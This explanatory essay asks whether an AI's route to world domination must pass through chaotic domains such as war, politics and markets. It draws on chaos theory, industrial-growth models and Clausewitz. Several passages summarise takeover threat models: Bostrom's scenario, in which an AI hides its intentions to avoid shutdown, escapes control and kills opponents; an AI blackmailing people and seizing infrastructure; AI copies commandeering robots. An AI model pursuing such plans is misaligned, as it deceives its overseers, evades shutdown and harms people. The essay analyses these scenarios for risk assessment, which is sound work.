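# Whether decisive strategic advantage depends on chaotic domains such as war, politics and markets

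## Decisive strategic advantage, chaos and the claim in dispute

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if people built a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The advantage could belong to the system itself or to a state or firm that controlled it.

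The threshold for a decisive strategic advantage is high and changes over time. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require more than the power to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI system that killed most of humanity but was destroyed in the process would not have held a decisive strategic advantage. Someone can therefore doubt that anyone will ever gain one and still think AI is extremely dangerous.

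People disagree about how an AI system, or its owners, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Some think engineering would be enough, through designing better machines, molecules and software and building the factories to produce them. An engineering path is a route that consists mainly of building, making, coding and deploying things. Others think every route to dominance runs through war, politics, markets and ecosystems, where small differences grow large and long plans fail. Critics of takeover scenarios often call those domains chaotic. The word has an exact meaning in mathematics and a much looser one in most writing about AI, and much of the dispute comes from switching between the two.

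### Chaos in the strict sense

A chaotic system obeys fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Mathematicians call this growth sensitive dependence, and it is the mark of chaos. In the popular example, a butterfly flaps its wings in Argentina and this leads to a tornado in Texas three weeks later. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains, a given state in a chaotic model always leads to the same future, so popular accounts are wrong to present chaos as a refutation of determinism. The future is hard to predict only because nobody ever knows the present state exactly.

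Growing errors alone don't make a system chaotic. If you multiply two nearby numbers by 1.1 at every step, they move apart exponentially, but both run off towards infinity, and calling that chaos isn't useful. A chaotic system must also keep its trajectories inside a limited region, so that paths that have separated fold back, come close and separate again. The graduate textbook ChaosBook illustrates this with a ball bouncing off round disks. With one or two disks, the possible paths separate and never meet again, but with three the ball can keep coming back, and the number of distinct routes it can take doubles with every bounce.

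How far ahead can anyone forecast such a system? Let δ be the error in the forecaster's knowledge of the starting state, and let λ (the Lyapunov exponent) be the average rate at which errors grow. After a time t the error is about δe^(λt). Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful; at the most generous, this is the size of the whole range of possible outcomes. The forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) reaches Δ, and solving for T gives

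T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. T is the prediction horizon. The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. (Some texts, ChaosBook among them, give the name "Lyapunov time" to T itself.)

The prediction horizon depends mostly on the growth rate λ, because λ is outside the logarithm in the formula and the measurement error δ is inside it. *Predictability*, a review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, calls the dependence on δ and Δ very weak. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds 2.3 Lyapunov times to the horizon, but is likely to require far more resources than the one before. A cleverer forecaster can reduce δ but not λ.

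The formula is an idealisation. Boffetta and colleagues point out that the Lyapunov exponent is properly defined only in the limit of very long times and arbitrarily fine accuracy. Real forecasters work with finite time and finite accuracy. ChaosBook calls the definition of chaos through such quantities "useless in practice" for systems observed in nature. For anything messier than a laboratory model, a computed horizon is a rough guide.

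### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, contains the best-known worked example in this dispute. It concerns only the three round disks near the top of a pinball table, set in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball keeps a constant speed, and the player wants it to stay among the disks for as long as possible.

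Suppose the launch is off to one side by a tiny distance δ. Because the disk is round, the ball hits a spot where the surface is tilted by at least δ/R relative to the intended spot. Reflection doubles this difference, so the intended and actual paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2δ/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least L × 2δ/R apart. Here L/R is 5/2, so that distance is at least 5δ.

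So every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or roughly 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball meant to strike a disk dead centre would miss it altogether. Heninger leaves out any error in the ball's velocity, which would make the ball miss sooner.

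The horizon formula gives the same result with λ = ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. It also shows that large gains in precision extend the forecast only slightly. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces, and one accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre allows six. A further ten-thousandfold improvement, to the width of an atom, adds only six more. Measuring a thousand times more precisely than that would add ln 1000/ln 5, or about four bounces.

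Heninger argues that nobody could predict a pinball's path for long because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more exactly one fixes the ball's position, the less certain its velocity becomes. That step seems too quick. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle starts to matter only at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, some ten million times smaller than an atom, and a forecaster working at that limit could predict about 22 bounces. The conclusion still largely holds, because heat would move the atoms of the disks by far more than that distance, and 22 bounces take little more than a second. But a limit on forecasting may not be a limit on playing well, since skilled players score most of their points where the ball does not move chaotically.

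### The weather, and what remains after the horizon

Outside of games, the standard example is the weather. According to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, simulations of the atmosphere do worse after about 10 days than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. Others put the limit at two weeks. Short-range forecasts have kept improving, but roughly linearly, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because computing power grows exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder. Weather models that learn from data may not extend the limit. Selz and Craig found that such models fail to capture the butterfly effect at all, according to Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*, so a confident long-range forecast from one of them is not evidence that the weather can be predicted further ahead.

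How much chaos limits a planner depends on how quickly it makes a system unpredictable. The ten-day figure applies to the atmosphere, and other systems have very different time scales. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the Lyapunov time of chaos in networks of neurons at typically under a second. The Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years, so chaos there doesn't limit any forecast people would want.

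Some prediction is still possible beyond the horizon. We can predict that Paris will be warmer next July than in January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day. Heninger and Johnson grant that this kind of statistical prediction, which forecasts averages or frequencies when individual outcomes can't be predicted, works for relatively simple chaotic systems. They add that it fails when the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, or when the system can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour and the exact starting point determines which. It matters a great deal which sort of system a war or an election resembles, because someone who plans on a large scale can often make do with good odds.

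### Other reasons why forecasts fail

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for chaos. Many things are hard to forecast for reasons unrelated to sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The distinction matters because intelligence helps with some of these reasons and not others.

One is noise, where the starting state only partly determines the future, as when a radioactive atom decays or a pollen grain jitters in water. Unlike in pinball, knowing the starting state more precisely doesn't make forecasts accurate for longer, and the most anyone can learn is the odds.

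Missing data is a different problem from chaos. A secret stockpile has a definite size, but the forecaster has not seen it. Boffetta and colleagues also distinguish chaos from the quantity of data needed to describe a large system fully, and from incomplete knowledge of the laws that govern most systems. More sensors, better spies and better science all help with these problems.

Some problems are hard because they require a lot of computation. In chess, the rules are simple and both players see the whole board, so there is no starting error to grow. The difficulty lies in the number of possible continuations. Extra computing power has helped a great deal, and the best chess programs have beaten the best humans since 1997.

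The last source of unpredictability is other people. When a trader spots a pattern in prices and trades on it, others follow and the pattern disappears. AI Impacts thinks markets probably contain some chaos but prefers to model them as "anti-inductive", meaning that any regularity attracts people whose actions destroy it. This adversarial unpredictability, unlike the other kinds, is relative. An army that reads its enemy better than the enemy reads it faces less unpredictability, whereas radioactive decay is equally unpredictable for everyone.

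A real war contains all of these at once, perhaps with chaos in the strict sense as well, and most people who call war or politics "chaotic" mean the whole mixture. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman trace the unpredictability to long time horizons and to large numbers of interacting agents who are themselves hard to predict. They concede in a footnote that such systems need not meet the formal requirements for chaos, though they keep sensitivity to initial conditions as the crucial part. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but the horizon formula and the proof that no intelligence could do better don't automatically apply to systems that are chaotic only in this looser sense. AI Impacts, which starts from the strict definition, says that many of the best examples of chaos are fluids, because physicists understand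 fluids well enough to prove that they are chaotic, whereas it describes food webs and markets only as "likely" examples.

### How the argument developed

The idea that an unpredictable world limits intelligence predates the present dispute. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, credits it to Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), and summarises it as the claim that extra intelligence brings little past a certain point, because the number of possibilities to evaluate grows exponentially. Benthall (2017), in *Don’t Fear the Reaper*, reached a similar conclusion without appealing to chaos. He modelled a reasoner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and argued that it can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself. Sotala accepted that the limits are real but objected that their existence does not mean humans are near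 them, and he thought an AI system could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

Barak and Edelman moved the argument from prediction in general to leadership, and concluded that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a system that plans for the long term. In the spring of 2023, AI Impacts followed with an investigation that applied the mathematics of chaos theory. It most clearly targeted stories in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events too subtle for humans to follow that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. AI Impacts argued that chaos theory makes this plan ridiculous, but admitted that few people's worries depend on it. It also argued that Barak and Edelman had given a reason to expect a smaller gap in skill between AI and humans, but had not shown that the gap is close to zero.

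In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger inferred that anyone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. Readers who replied on the forum LessWrong mostly disputed that inference rather than his arithmetic. In the longest reply, a reader objected that the calculation describes a table with no player, and that a limit of 1,200 bounces would have supported the conclusion about skill just as well as a limit of 12. Another commenter wrote that "the AI doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". A separate post, *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, argues that the same reasoning would show that humans cannot carry out plans either. On this account, those who doubt that an AI could take over would have to show that humanity has already found most of the regularity there is to find, and nobody has shown that.

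### Three questions

The argument that chaos would prevent anyone from taking over the world assumes that the path to a decisive strategic advantage must enter chaotic domains, that chaos limits what anyone can do there, and that this limit shrinks the stronger side's lead by enough to matter. If any of these assumptions is clearly false, the argument fails, though other obstacles might remain.

A path to decisive strategic advantage may not have to enter chaotic domains. Bostrom lists several abilities that could carry a superintelligence to power. Hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the improvement of AI systems look like engineering, while social manipulation and strategizing involve other people from the start. If the engineering abilities are sufficient, the unpredictability of politics doesn't matter, but it does if building factories also requires permits, suppliers,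 allies or a peaceful border.

Whether chaos limits anyone in these domains depends on what kind of forecast their plan needs. A forecast horizon of ten days ruins a plan that requires knowing the weather on day thirty, but it matters much less to someone who can look again each morning and adjust, or who needs only to be right more often than not. The strict sense of "chaos" is therefore useful here, because anyone who invokes it has to name a horizon and compare it with the length of the plan.

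A limit that applies to both sides does not necessarily shrink the stronger side's lead. If neither of two fleets can forecast a storm, the larger fleet still has its advantage in size. But if the limit is low enough, the weaker side can reach it too. A child who has learned tic-tac-toe can force a draw against any opponent, including a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman's argument requires long-range strategy to be at least somewhat like tic-tac-toe in this respect, while their critics think it is much more like chess.

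## The case that the path is mostly engineering

Someone can believe that engineering would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage and still agree that nobody can forecast a war or an election. On this view, most of the work happens in factories, laboratories and data centres, where people have long known how to keep errors small. Politics and conflict come in only late, when one side is so far ahead that the details of the struggle no longer affect who wins.

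Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*. He lists six abilities and calls them "superpowers", a term he reserves for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, gives the uses of each. Intelligence amplification lets a system improve itself. Strategizing helps it reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation helps it win support and escape human control. Hacking lets it steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research gives it weapons, surveillance and space transport, and economic productivity earns the money for everything else. A system may not need all six at the start, because some abilities can produce others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research might be able to build its own social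 skills.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. The system then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and acquires any superpowers it lacks. In the third phase, it secretly draws up a robust long-term plan, hides its intentions to avoid being shut down, and escapes human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's book, includes a passage in which he claims that we can predict the result without knowing exactly how the system would achieve it, at least if it has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

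Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reason in much the same way. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which is sure to beat any human even though we can't predict its moves. They call predicting the winner an "easy call" and predicting the route a "hard call". However, we have a vast record of Stockfish's games under fixed rules and nothing similar for superintelligence. The route they sketch also begins with people. An AI system earns money and pays humans to act for it, or steals secrets and blackmails them, then gains control of infrastructure and finally of robots.

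In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It might have 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The geniuses would have no bodies, but he argues that they could take over existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or build more. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* had argued that even systems no cleverer than people could win by being numerous and well coordinated. Amodei's geniuses, however, work on relationship building and statecraft as well as engineering.

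The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and us to be like the gap between a man and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have vastly larger brains than mice but have not come to dominate other species. The most persuasive engineering arguments avoid this problem because they depend on countable things, such as factories, robots and chips, rather than on intelligence in general.

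### Why errors stay small in designed things

In Heninger's pinball example, every bounce multiplies the inherited error by at least five. Engineers generally try to make this factor less than one. Suppose each step of a process multiplies the error it inherits by a factor a and adds a fresh error of at most w. When a is greater than 1, errors grow. When a is less than 1, the error of a process that starts without any never exceeds w/(1 − a), however many steps follow. If each step halves the inherited error, for example, the total stays below 2w.

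Factories use tolerances, the margins within which each part must fall, to keep *a*, the factor by which an error multiplies at each step, close to zero. An inspector compares each part with the drawing, not with the previous part, so one part's error doesn't affect the next. If every part is within a tenth of a millimetre of the right length, ten parts laid end to end are at most one millimetre out. If errors grew as they do in pinball, a tenth of a millimetre would become almost a kilometre after ten steps. Modular design also contains faults, because a mechanic can replace a failed bearing with another of the same size without changing the rest of the machine.

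Errors are harder to control when factories build other factories, because each generation of machine tools cuts the next and can pass on its flaws. The remedy is a standard that doesn't depend on the previous generation. Manufacturers have one for length, since the metre is defined by the speed of light and any laboratory with the right equipment can reproduce it. An industry that copies itself would also have to copy the inspectors who check its machines.

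Molecules need no tolerances, because two molecules of the same compound are identical. Many proteins fold into the same shape from a great many starting arrangements, even as water molecules constantly collide with them. Cells proofread their DNA as they copy it. Designing a new molecular machine is much less certain, but a failed experiment costs little and a laboratory can run thousands at once, so researchers can find a design that works without predicting it. However, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) note in *The Industrial Explosion* that some technologies may not speed up until the physical economy has already begun to grow, because experiments need infrastructure. And a machine that copied itself outdoors would be part of an ecosystem, where copies can mutate and compete.

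Software can be very sensitive to small errors, since a single wrong character can crash a program. But a programmer can usually reproduce the crash, find the character and correct it. Programmers also test a copy before they release it, and if the release fails they go back to the last version that worked. Amodei expects one powerful model to run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would let them run many tests quickly. But going back to an earlier version can't undo a leaked secret or an attack that the victim has noticed.

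Digital hardware continually removes small errors. A logic gate that receives a slightly weak signal still puts out a clean one, so small voltage faults don't build up over billions of operations. Chipmakers also test finished chips and throw away the bad ones.

Designers can also choose which systems to work with. AI Impacts gives the example of city planners, who try to keep traffic from becoming chaotic. Several replies to Heninger and Johnson's essay on superintelligence and omniscience make the point more generally. One commenter wrote that people who wanted plans from a well-behaved AI would not ask it to predict unpredictable things, and it would offer plans that don't depend on predicting them. Another pointed out that people cope with the weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. For example, a factory roof keeps rain from disrupting the assembly line.

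So anyone with a long plan has a reason to make the world less chaotic. But for someone who seeks dominance, much of the unpredictability comes from rivals, who can't be shut out like the weather. To make rivals predictable, the planner would have to disarm them, deceive them or buy them off, and none of these is engineering in the usual sense.

### Factories that build factories

A third commenter on the same essay imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. It would be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient. Its advantage would come from scale, and the argument for an industrial explosion is about how quickly someone could reach such a scale.

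Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, use the term for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold through better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs. Robots then replace the workers. A whole set of factories could produce every machine it contains, though no single robot would copy itself. In the last stage, tiny machines build things atom by atom. Smaller things can copy themselves faster; some bacteria, for example, double in hours.

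They estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first is that American manufacturing produces about one dollar of value a year for every two dollars of physical capital, so the capital could reproduce itself in two years. They think good management by AI would cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The need for new factories and the cost of haste lengthen the doubling time, and cheap AI labour shortens it again, to about a year. They call the work a rough research note, and at the end of the appendix that derives the one-year figure, they suggest "a few years" instead.

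After that, growth might accelerate. In many industries, costs fall by half after total production has doubled several times. Davidson and Hadshar infer that robot numbers would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled, and that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Bostrom mentions a bolder extrapolation from the economist Robin Hanson's estimates. These put the typical doubling time of the world economy at 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 for farmers and 6.3 for industrial society. Another jump of similar size would bring it down to about two weeks, though two past transitions are weak evidence for predicting a third.

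*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the labour and its output went back into building more of itself. Binder defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Using the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, he finds that output would double roughly every year even without new technology, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If half of the output went to consumption, it would still double every 20 months.

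Binder also answers some objections with arithmetic. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would slow growth very little. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every one. He admits that the start would be slow, because few robots exist today. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

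Wassily Leontief, who invented the tables behind Binder's method, used them in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Most of the economy's detail turned out not to matter for this forecast, but it also did not have to allow for an enemy trying to destroy the steelworks. An EA Forum post that shares Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes a different criticism, that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This seems right, because the tables only show how fast the machines could copy themselves if people built them and let them run.

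### A race between two growth rates

Suppose an actor that produces 1% of world output doubles its output every year, while the other 99% grows by 3% a year. After t years the actor produces 2^t units and the rest of the world produces 99 × 1.03^t. They are equal when

t = ln 99 / (ln 2 − ln 1.03) ≈ 6.9 years.

The actor would produce more than everyone else combined in about seven years. If its output doubled every two years instead, this would take about 14.5 years.

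| Starting share of world output | Output doubles every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9 years | 14.5 years | 32.0 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 6.9 years | 15.3 years |
| 25% | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 7.6 years |

A planner who misjudges the growth rate gets the date wrong by a moderate amount. If the actor's output takes 10% longer to double than the planner thought, the crossing comes after 7.7 years instead of 6.9. If the actor starts with half a percent of world output instead of one percent, it crosses about a year later. The output forecast gets worse with time. With the same 10% error in doubling time, the planner expects output after seven years to be 128 times its starting level, but it is about 82 times. But the paths never fold back on each other, as they would in a chaotic system like the weather, so a small error doesn't turn the winner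 into the loser.

The prediction depends much more on the assumption that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3%. If everyone else copies the technology and starts doubling every year too, the actor's share stops rising. An actor that starts with 1% would therefore have to keep the technology to itself for nearly seven years. Binder points out that a two-year head start means four times the production, but that would raise this actor's share only from 1% to a little under 4%. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the United States' share, would need a head start of less than two years.

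The race changes if larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. Once output can buy more labour in the form of machines, the growth rate may rise with output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. If two blocs start with 51% and 49% of world output, the larger is about five times the size of the other by the time it has grown a hundredfold, and about 42 times by the time it has grown a thousandfold.

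Here a small difference becomes a large one, although the equation isn't chaotic. Anyone who knows which bloc is larger can predict the winner, but near the halfway mark, which bloc is larger might depend on which side one medium-sized country joins. Forethought reaches a similar threshold for a different reason. A country with less than half of world output can't outgrow the others if they trade with one another, because the trading bloc as a whole grows faster. The size of a bloc depends on alliances, so this argument about industrial growth also depends on diplomacy.

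Forethought finds the objection about copying the hardest to answer. Countries behind the frontier can take apart a chip or a robot, hire spies or train their models on the leader's. American firms would also want to sell to factories abroad, where most of the world's workers and machines are. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of its technology. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would be easier than Forethought suggests, since a company staffed by AI systems has no human employees to leak or spy. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could win with a sizeable head start, provided nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo.

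A single company has a harder task. In Forethought's example, it controls $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If it has nine months before rivals catch up in AI, its capital has to double every month to pass the rest of the world's, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought at first bet against growth this fast immediately after AGI, but later judged it more plausible if AI software had already improved itself dramatically. The government would also have to let this happen, despite strong national security reasons to stop it.

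### From regular parts to a regular whole

Even if every stage of the path is regular, the connections between stages may make the whole path unstable. A single pendulum swings regularly, but if you hang a second one from it and let both swing widely, their motion is chaotic.

Under the error formula, connecting two processes that each correct their own errors can make those errors grow. Suppose each process halves its own error at every step but also picks up 30% of the other's. If both errors start out equal, each shrinks by a factor of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 per step. If each process picks up all of the other's error, the factor is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and an error of one millimetre passes half a metre in 16 steps, even though each process still halves its own error. A power station and a turbine factory could be connected in this way if a fault at either one held up the other.

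Engineers use stockpiles, spare capacity and standard interfaces so that a late delivery doesn't stop everything downstream. Leontief's steel forecast suggests that a whole economy can be regular enough to plan, at least in peacetime, although large projects often run late. An economy that puts nearly all its output into growth would probably keep less in reserve, so a fault would spread further.

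The chance to try again matters even more. Suppose a plan has 20 stages, each with a 95% chance of success, and one failure ruins it. The plan succeeds about 36% of the time. If the planner can notice a failure at any stage and repeat that stage once, the figure rises to about 95%. This assumes that failures are independent, and a flawed design might well fail the same way twice. Most of the advantages of engineering come from being able to test, fail and try again.

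In Bostrom's account of an AI takeover, a system can repeat a failed experiment during covert preparation, as long as the failure doesn't expose it. Once it acts openly, a failure warns its opponents, and it can't restore the earlier conditions and try again. The engineering argument is therefore more convincing for the build-up than for the takeover itself.

On Forethought's peaceful route, a country outgrows the others without having to attack anyone. But it would have to keep its technology from spreading for years in full view of its rivals, who might respond with embargoes or force, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Forethought sets aside whether rivals would intervene militarily.

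## The case that war, politics, markets and ecosystems cannot be avoided

The opposite view starts with rivals who might intervene. Its supporters see dominance as a relation to other people, so nobody can build it the way they build a bridge, which stands or falls whatever the neighbours think. Whether a factory gives its owner power over the neighbours depends on what the neighbours have themselves, what they know about the factory and what they do about it.

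The necessity argument is roughly that anyone who wants to dominate the world by building things needs land, money, materials, and workers or robots, most of which belong to someone else at first. The builder can buy them, which means dealing in markets. Governments have to allow the building or fail to notice it. If the finished machines threaten anyone, those people will try to stop the builder with laws, embargoes or weapons. So even a builder whose machines never fail has to deal with people who react. Someone can accept this argument and still agree that factories keep their errors small and that output could double every year.

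Barak and Edelman suggest in a footnote that an AI system trying to take over the world might have to set up many companies to earn large sums, win political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories without anyone detecting them. Of these, only building the laboratories is an engineering task, and the hardest part of that may be keeping them secret.

### Where each domain comes in

An AI system seeking a decisive advantage would encounter markets first, and they look like the least troublesome of the four domains. It can earn steadily by selling good software without forecasting any prices, as most firms do. Trading may suit it too, since Barak and Edelman class picking shares for next week's return as a short-term goal, unlike a strategy to raise a company's value over ten years. Supplies are harder to secure, because a builder who needs advanced chips depends on a handful of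 firms, and a government can order them to stop selling.

Politics matters because it determines who gets permission to act and who gives the orders. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites the scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard worked on the atomic bomb and Alan Turing on German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge, because only governments could enrich uranium and intercept messages on the scale required. The comparison is imperfect, since the scientists weren't trying to seize power. Still, their intellectual lead over their leaders was about as large as people ever have over one another, and it didn't give them control by itself.

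War becomes relevant when somebody resists. The builder can't count on everyone giving up without a fight, and so has to plan for opponents who are making plans of their own.

The case is weaker for ecosystems. Someone who builds chips, robots and power stations doesn't need to control a food web. A state needs harvests, but it can store grain and import food, and an AI system doesn't need food. Weather can flood a factory, but a sea wall prevents most of that flooding. Ecosystems become unavoidable only on routes to decisive strategic advantage that release living or self-replicating things into the environment.

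Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a route. They call trees self-replicating factories that spin air into wood, and their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to master DNA well enough to design life forms. The reviewer finds this hard to reconcile with their statement in the same book that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the rules of evolution. The two claims are compatible up to a point, because predicting what unguided evolution will produce is much harder than designing one organism and testing it. But an organism that leaves the laboratory evolves without guidance, and its designer would then face the prediction problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call unsolvable.

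The holder of a decisive strategic advantage would care what the organism did after its release, because it might mutate and attack the holder's own people or crops. An attacker who only wanted to kill people might not care. So markets, politics and war seem to be involved in nearly every route to such an advantage, and ecosystems only in the biological ones.

### Clausewitz and the opponent who reacts

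The classic argument that war differs from engineering comes from *On War*, which Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, left unfinished when he died in 1831. He wrote that the "mechanical arts" work on dead matter, whereas a commander acts on a living opponent who reacts. He concluded that looking for laws of war like the laws of matter was bound to lead to one mistake after another. He compared war to a wrestling match, in which the bodies take positions that neither wrestler could hold without the other pushing back.

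The historian Alan Beyerchen argued in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992) that Clausewitz understood war as a nonlinear system, in which effects may be out of proportion to their causes or the whole may differ from the sum of its parts. In one of Beyerchen's examples, the army defeated in a major battle loses more morale than the winner gains. Soldiers then desert and abandon their weapons, which lowers morale further and leads more soldiers to leave. Clausewitz also thought that tension between two states could be so high that the slightest quarrel would set off an explosion.

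Clausewitz used the word "friction" for whatever makes real war differ from war on paper. "Everything in war is simple, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. An army consists of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay that nobody foresaw. Beyerchen finds two ideas in the word, resistance that wears an army down and noise that garbles orders going down the ranks and reports coming up.

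An army of identical machines would presumably suffer less from resistance, because machines don't get frightened or homesick. It could also pass messages more accurately than people do. But better internal communication wouldn't stop the noise that comes from the enemy, who jams radios, hides tanks and sends false reports.

Chance is the other great source of uncertainty in *On War*, and Beyerchen sorts it into three kinds distinguished by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Chance may come from a very large number of small causes, as with dice, which statistics can handle. It may come from a tiny cause that grows, which is now called chaos. Or it may come from analysts studying parts of the world separately when those parts affect each other. For example, a planner who models a factory and an election separately will be surprised when a strike at the factory decides the election. More computing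 power would help with the dice, but to avoid the surprise the planner has to include the right things in the model. Clausewitz compared war to cards, where a player can calculate odds but also has to read the other players.

At the end of his first chapter, Clausewitz likened the theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, which stand for the passions of the people, the chances that commanders face, and the policy of the government. A pendulum soon comes to rest over one or two magnets. Over three equally strong magnets, it may dart about for a long time on a path that nobody can repeat exactly. Beyerchen doesn't claim that Clausewitz foresaw chaos theory. *War Is the Storm* (2022), an article in the US Naval War College Review, goes further and places complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory.

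Beyerchen interprets Clausewitz's *On War* and doesn't measure how quickly errors grow in real wars. A nonlinear system also need not be chaotic, and Forethought's equation for two economic blocs is one that isn't. Even the pendulum can stop in only a limited number of places, and if one magnet were much stronger than the others, it would nearly always stop at that one.

Clausewitz also thought that commanders' intelligence matters even though war is unpredictable. He agreed with Napoleon that many of a commander's decisions resemble mathematical problems worthy of Newton or Euler. Since nobody can solve these problems exactly, he expected commanders to rely on trained judgement, and he thought some had far more of it than others.

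He also allowed that war sometimes behaves in a regular way. For example, he wrote that the less you demand of an opponent, the less effort the opponent will make to deny it to you. Complete world domination is the largest possible demand, so by this rule it should provoke the strongest resistance, unless the other side learns of the demand too late.

### Limits that more intelligence does not remove

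Amodei is far more optimistic about what intelligence can do, but he too thinks other things will limit it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay about the benefits of AI, written before *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells take time to grow and people take time to answer. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are too few experiments to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a powerful AI to predict much better than people can now. Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

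Amodei accepts the argument from the horizon formula, but of the limits he describes, only complex and chaotic systems match it. The constraints from humans bear more directly on the necessity argument. He mentions nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as inventions that worked technically but achieved much less than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears.

In Amodei's view, a well-behaved AI would accept such constraints. He doesn't say the same of an AI that ignores human wishes, so the list needs correcting when someone applies it to conquest. A conqueror can break a planning law instead of getting permission, but it then has to deal with resistance from the people who made the law, who may send the police.

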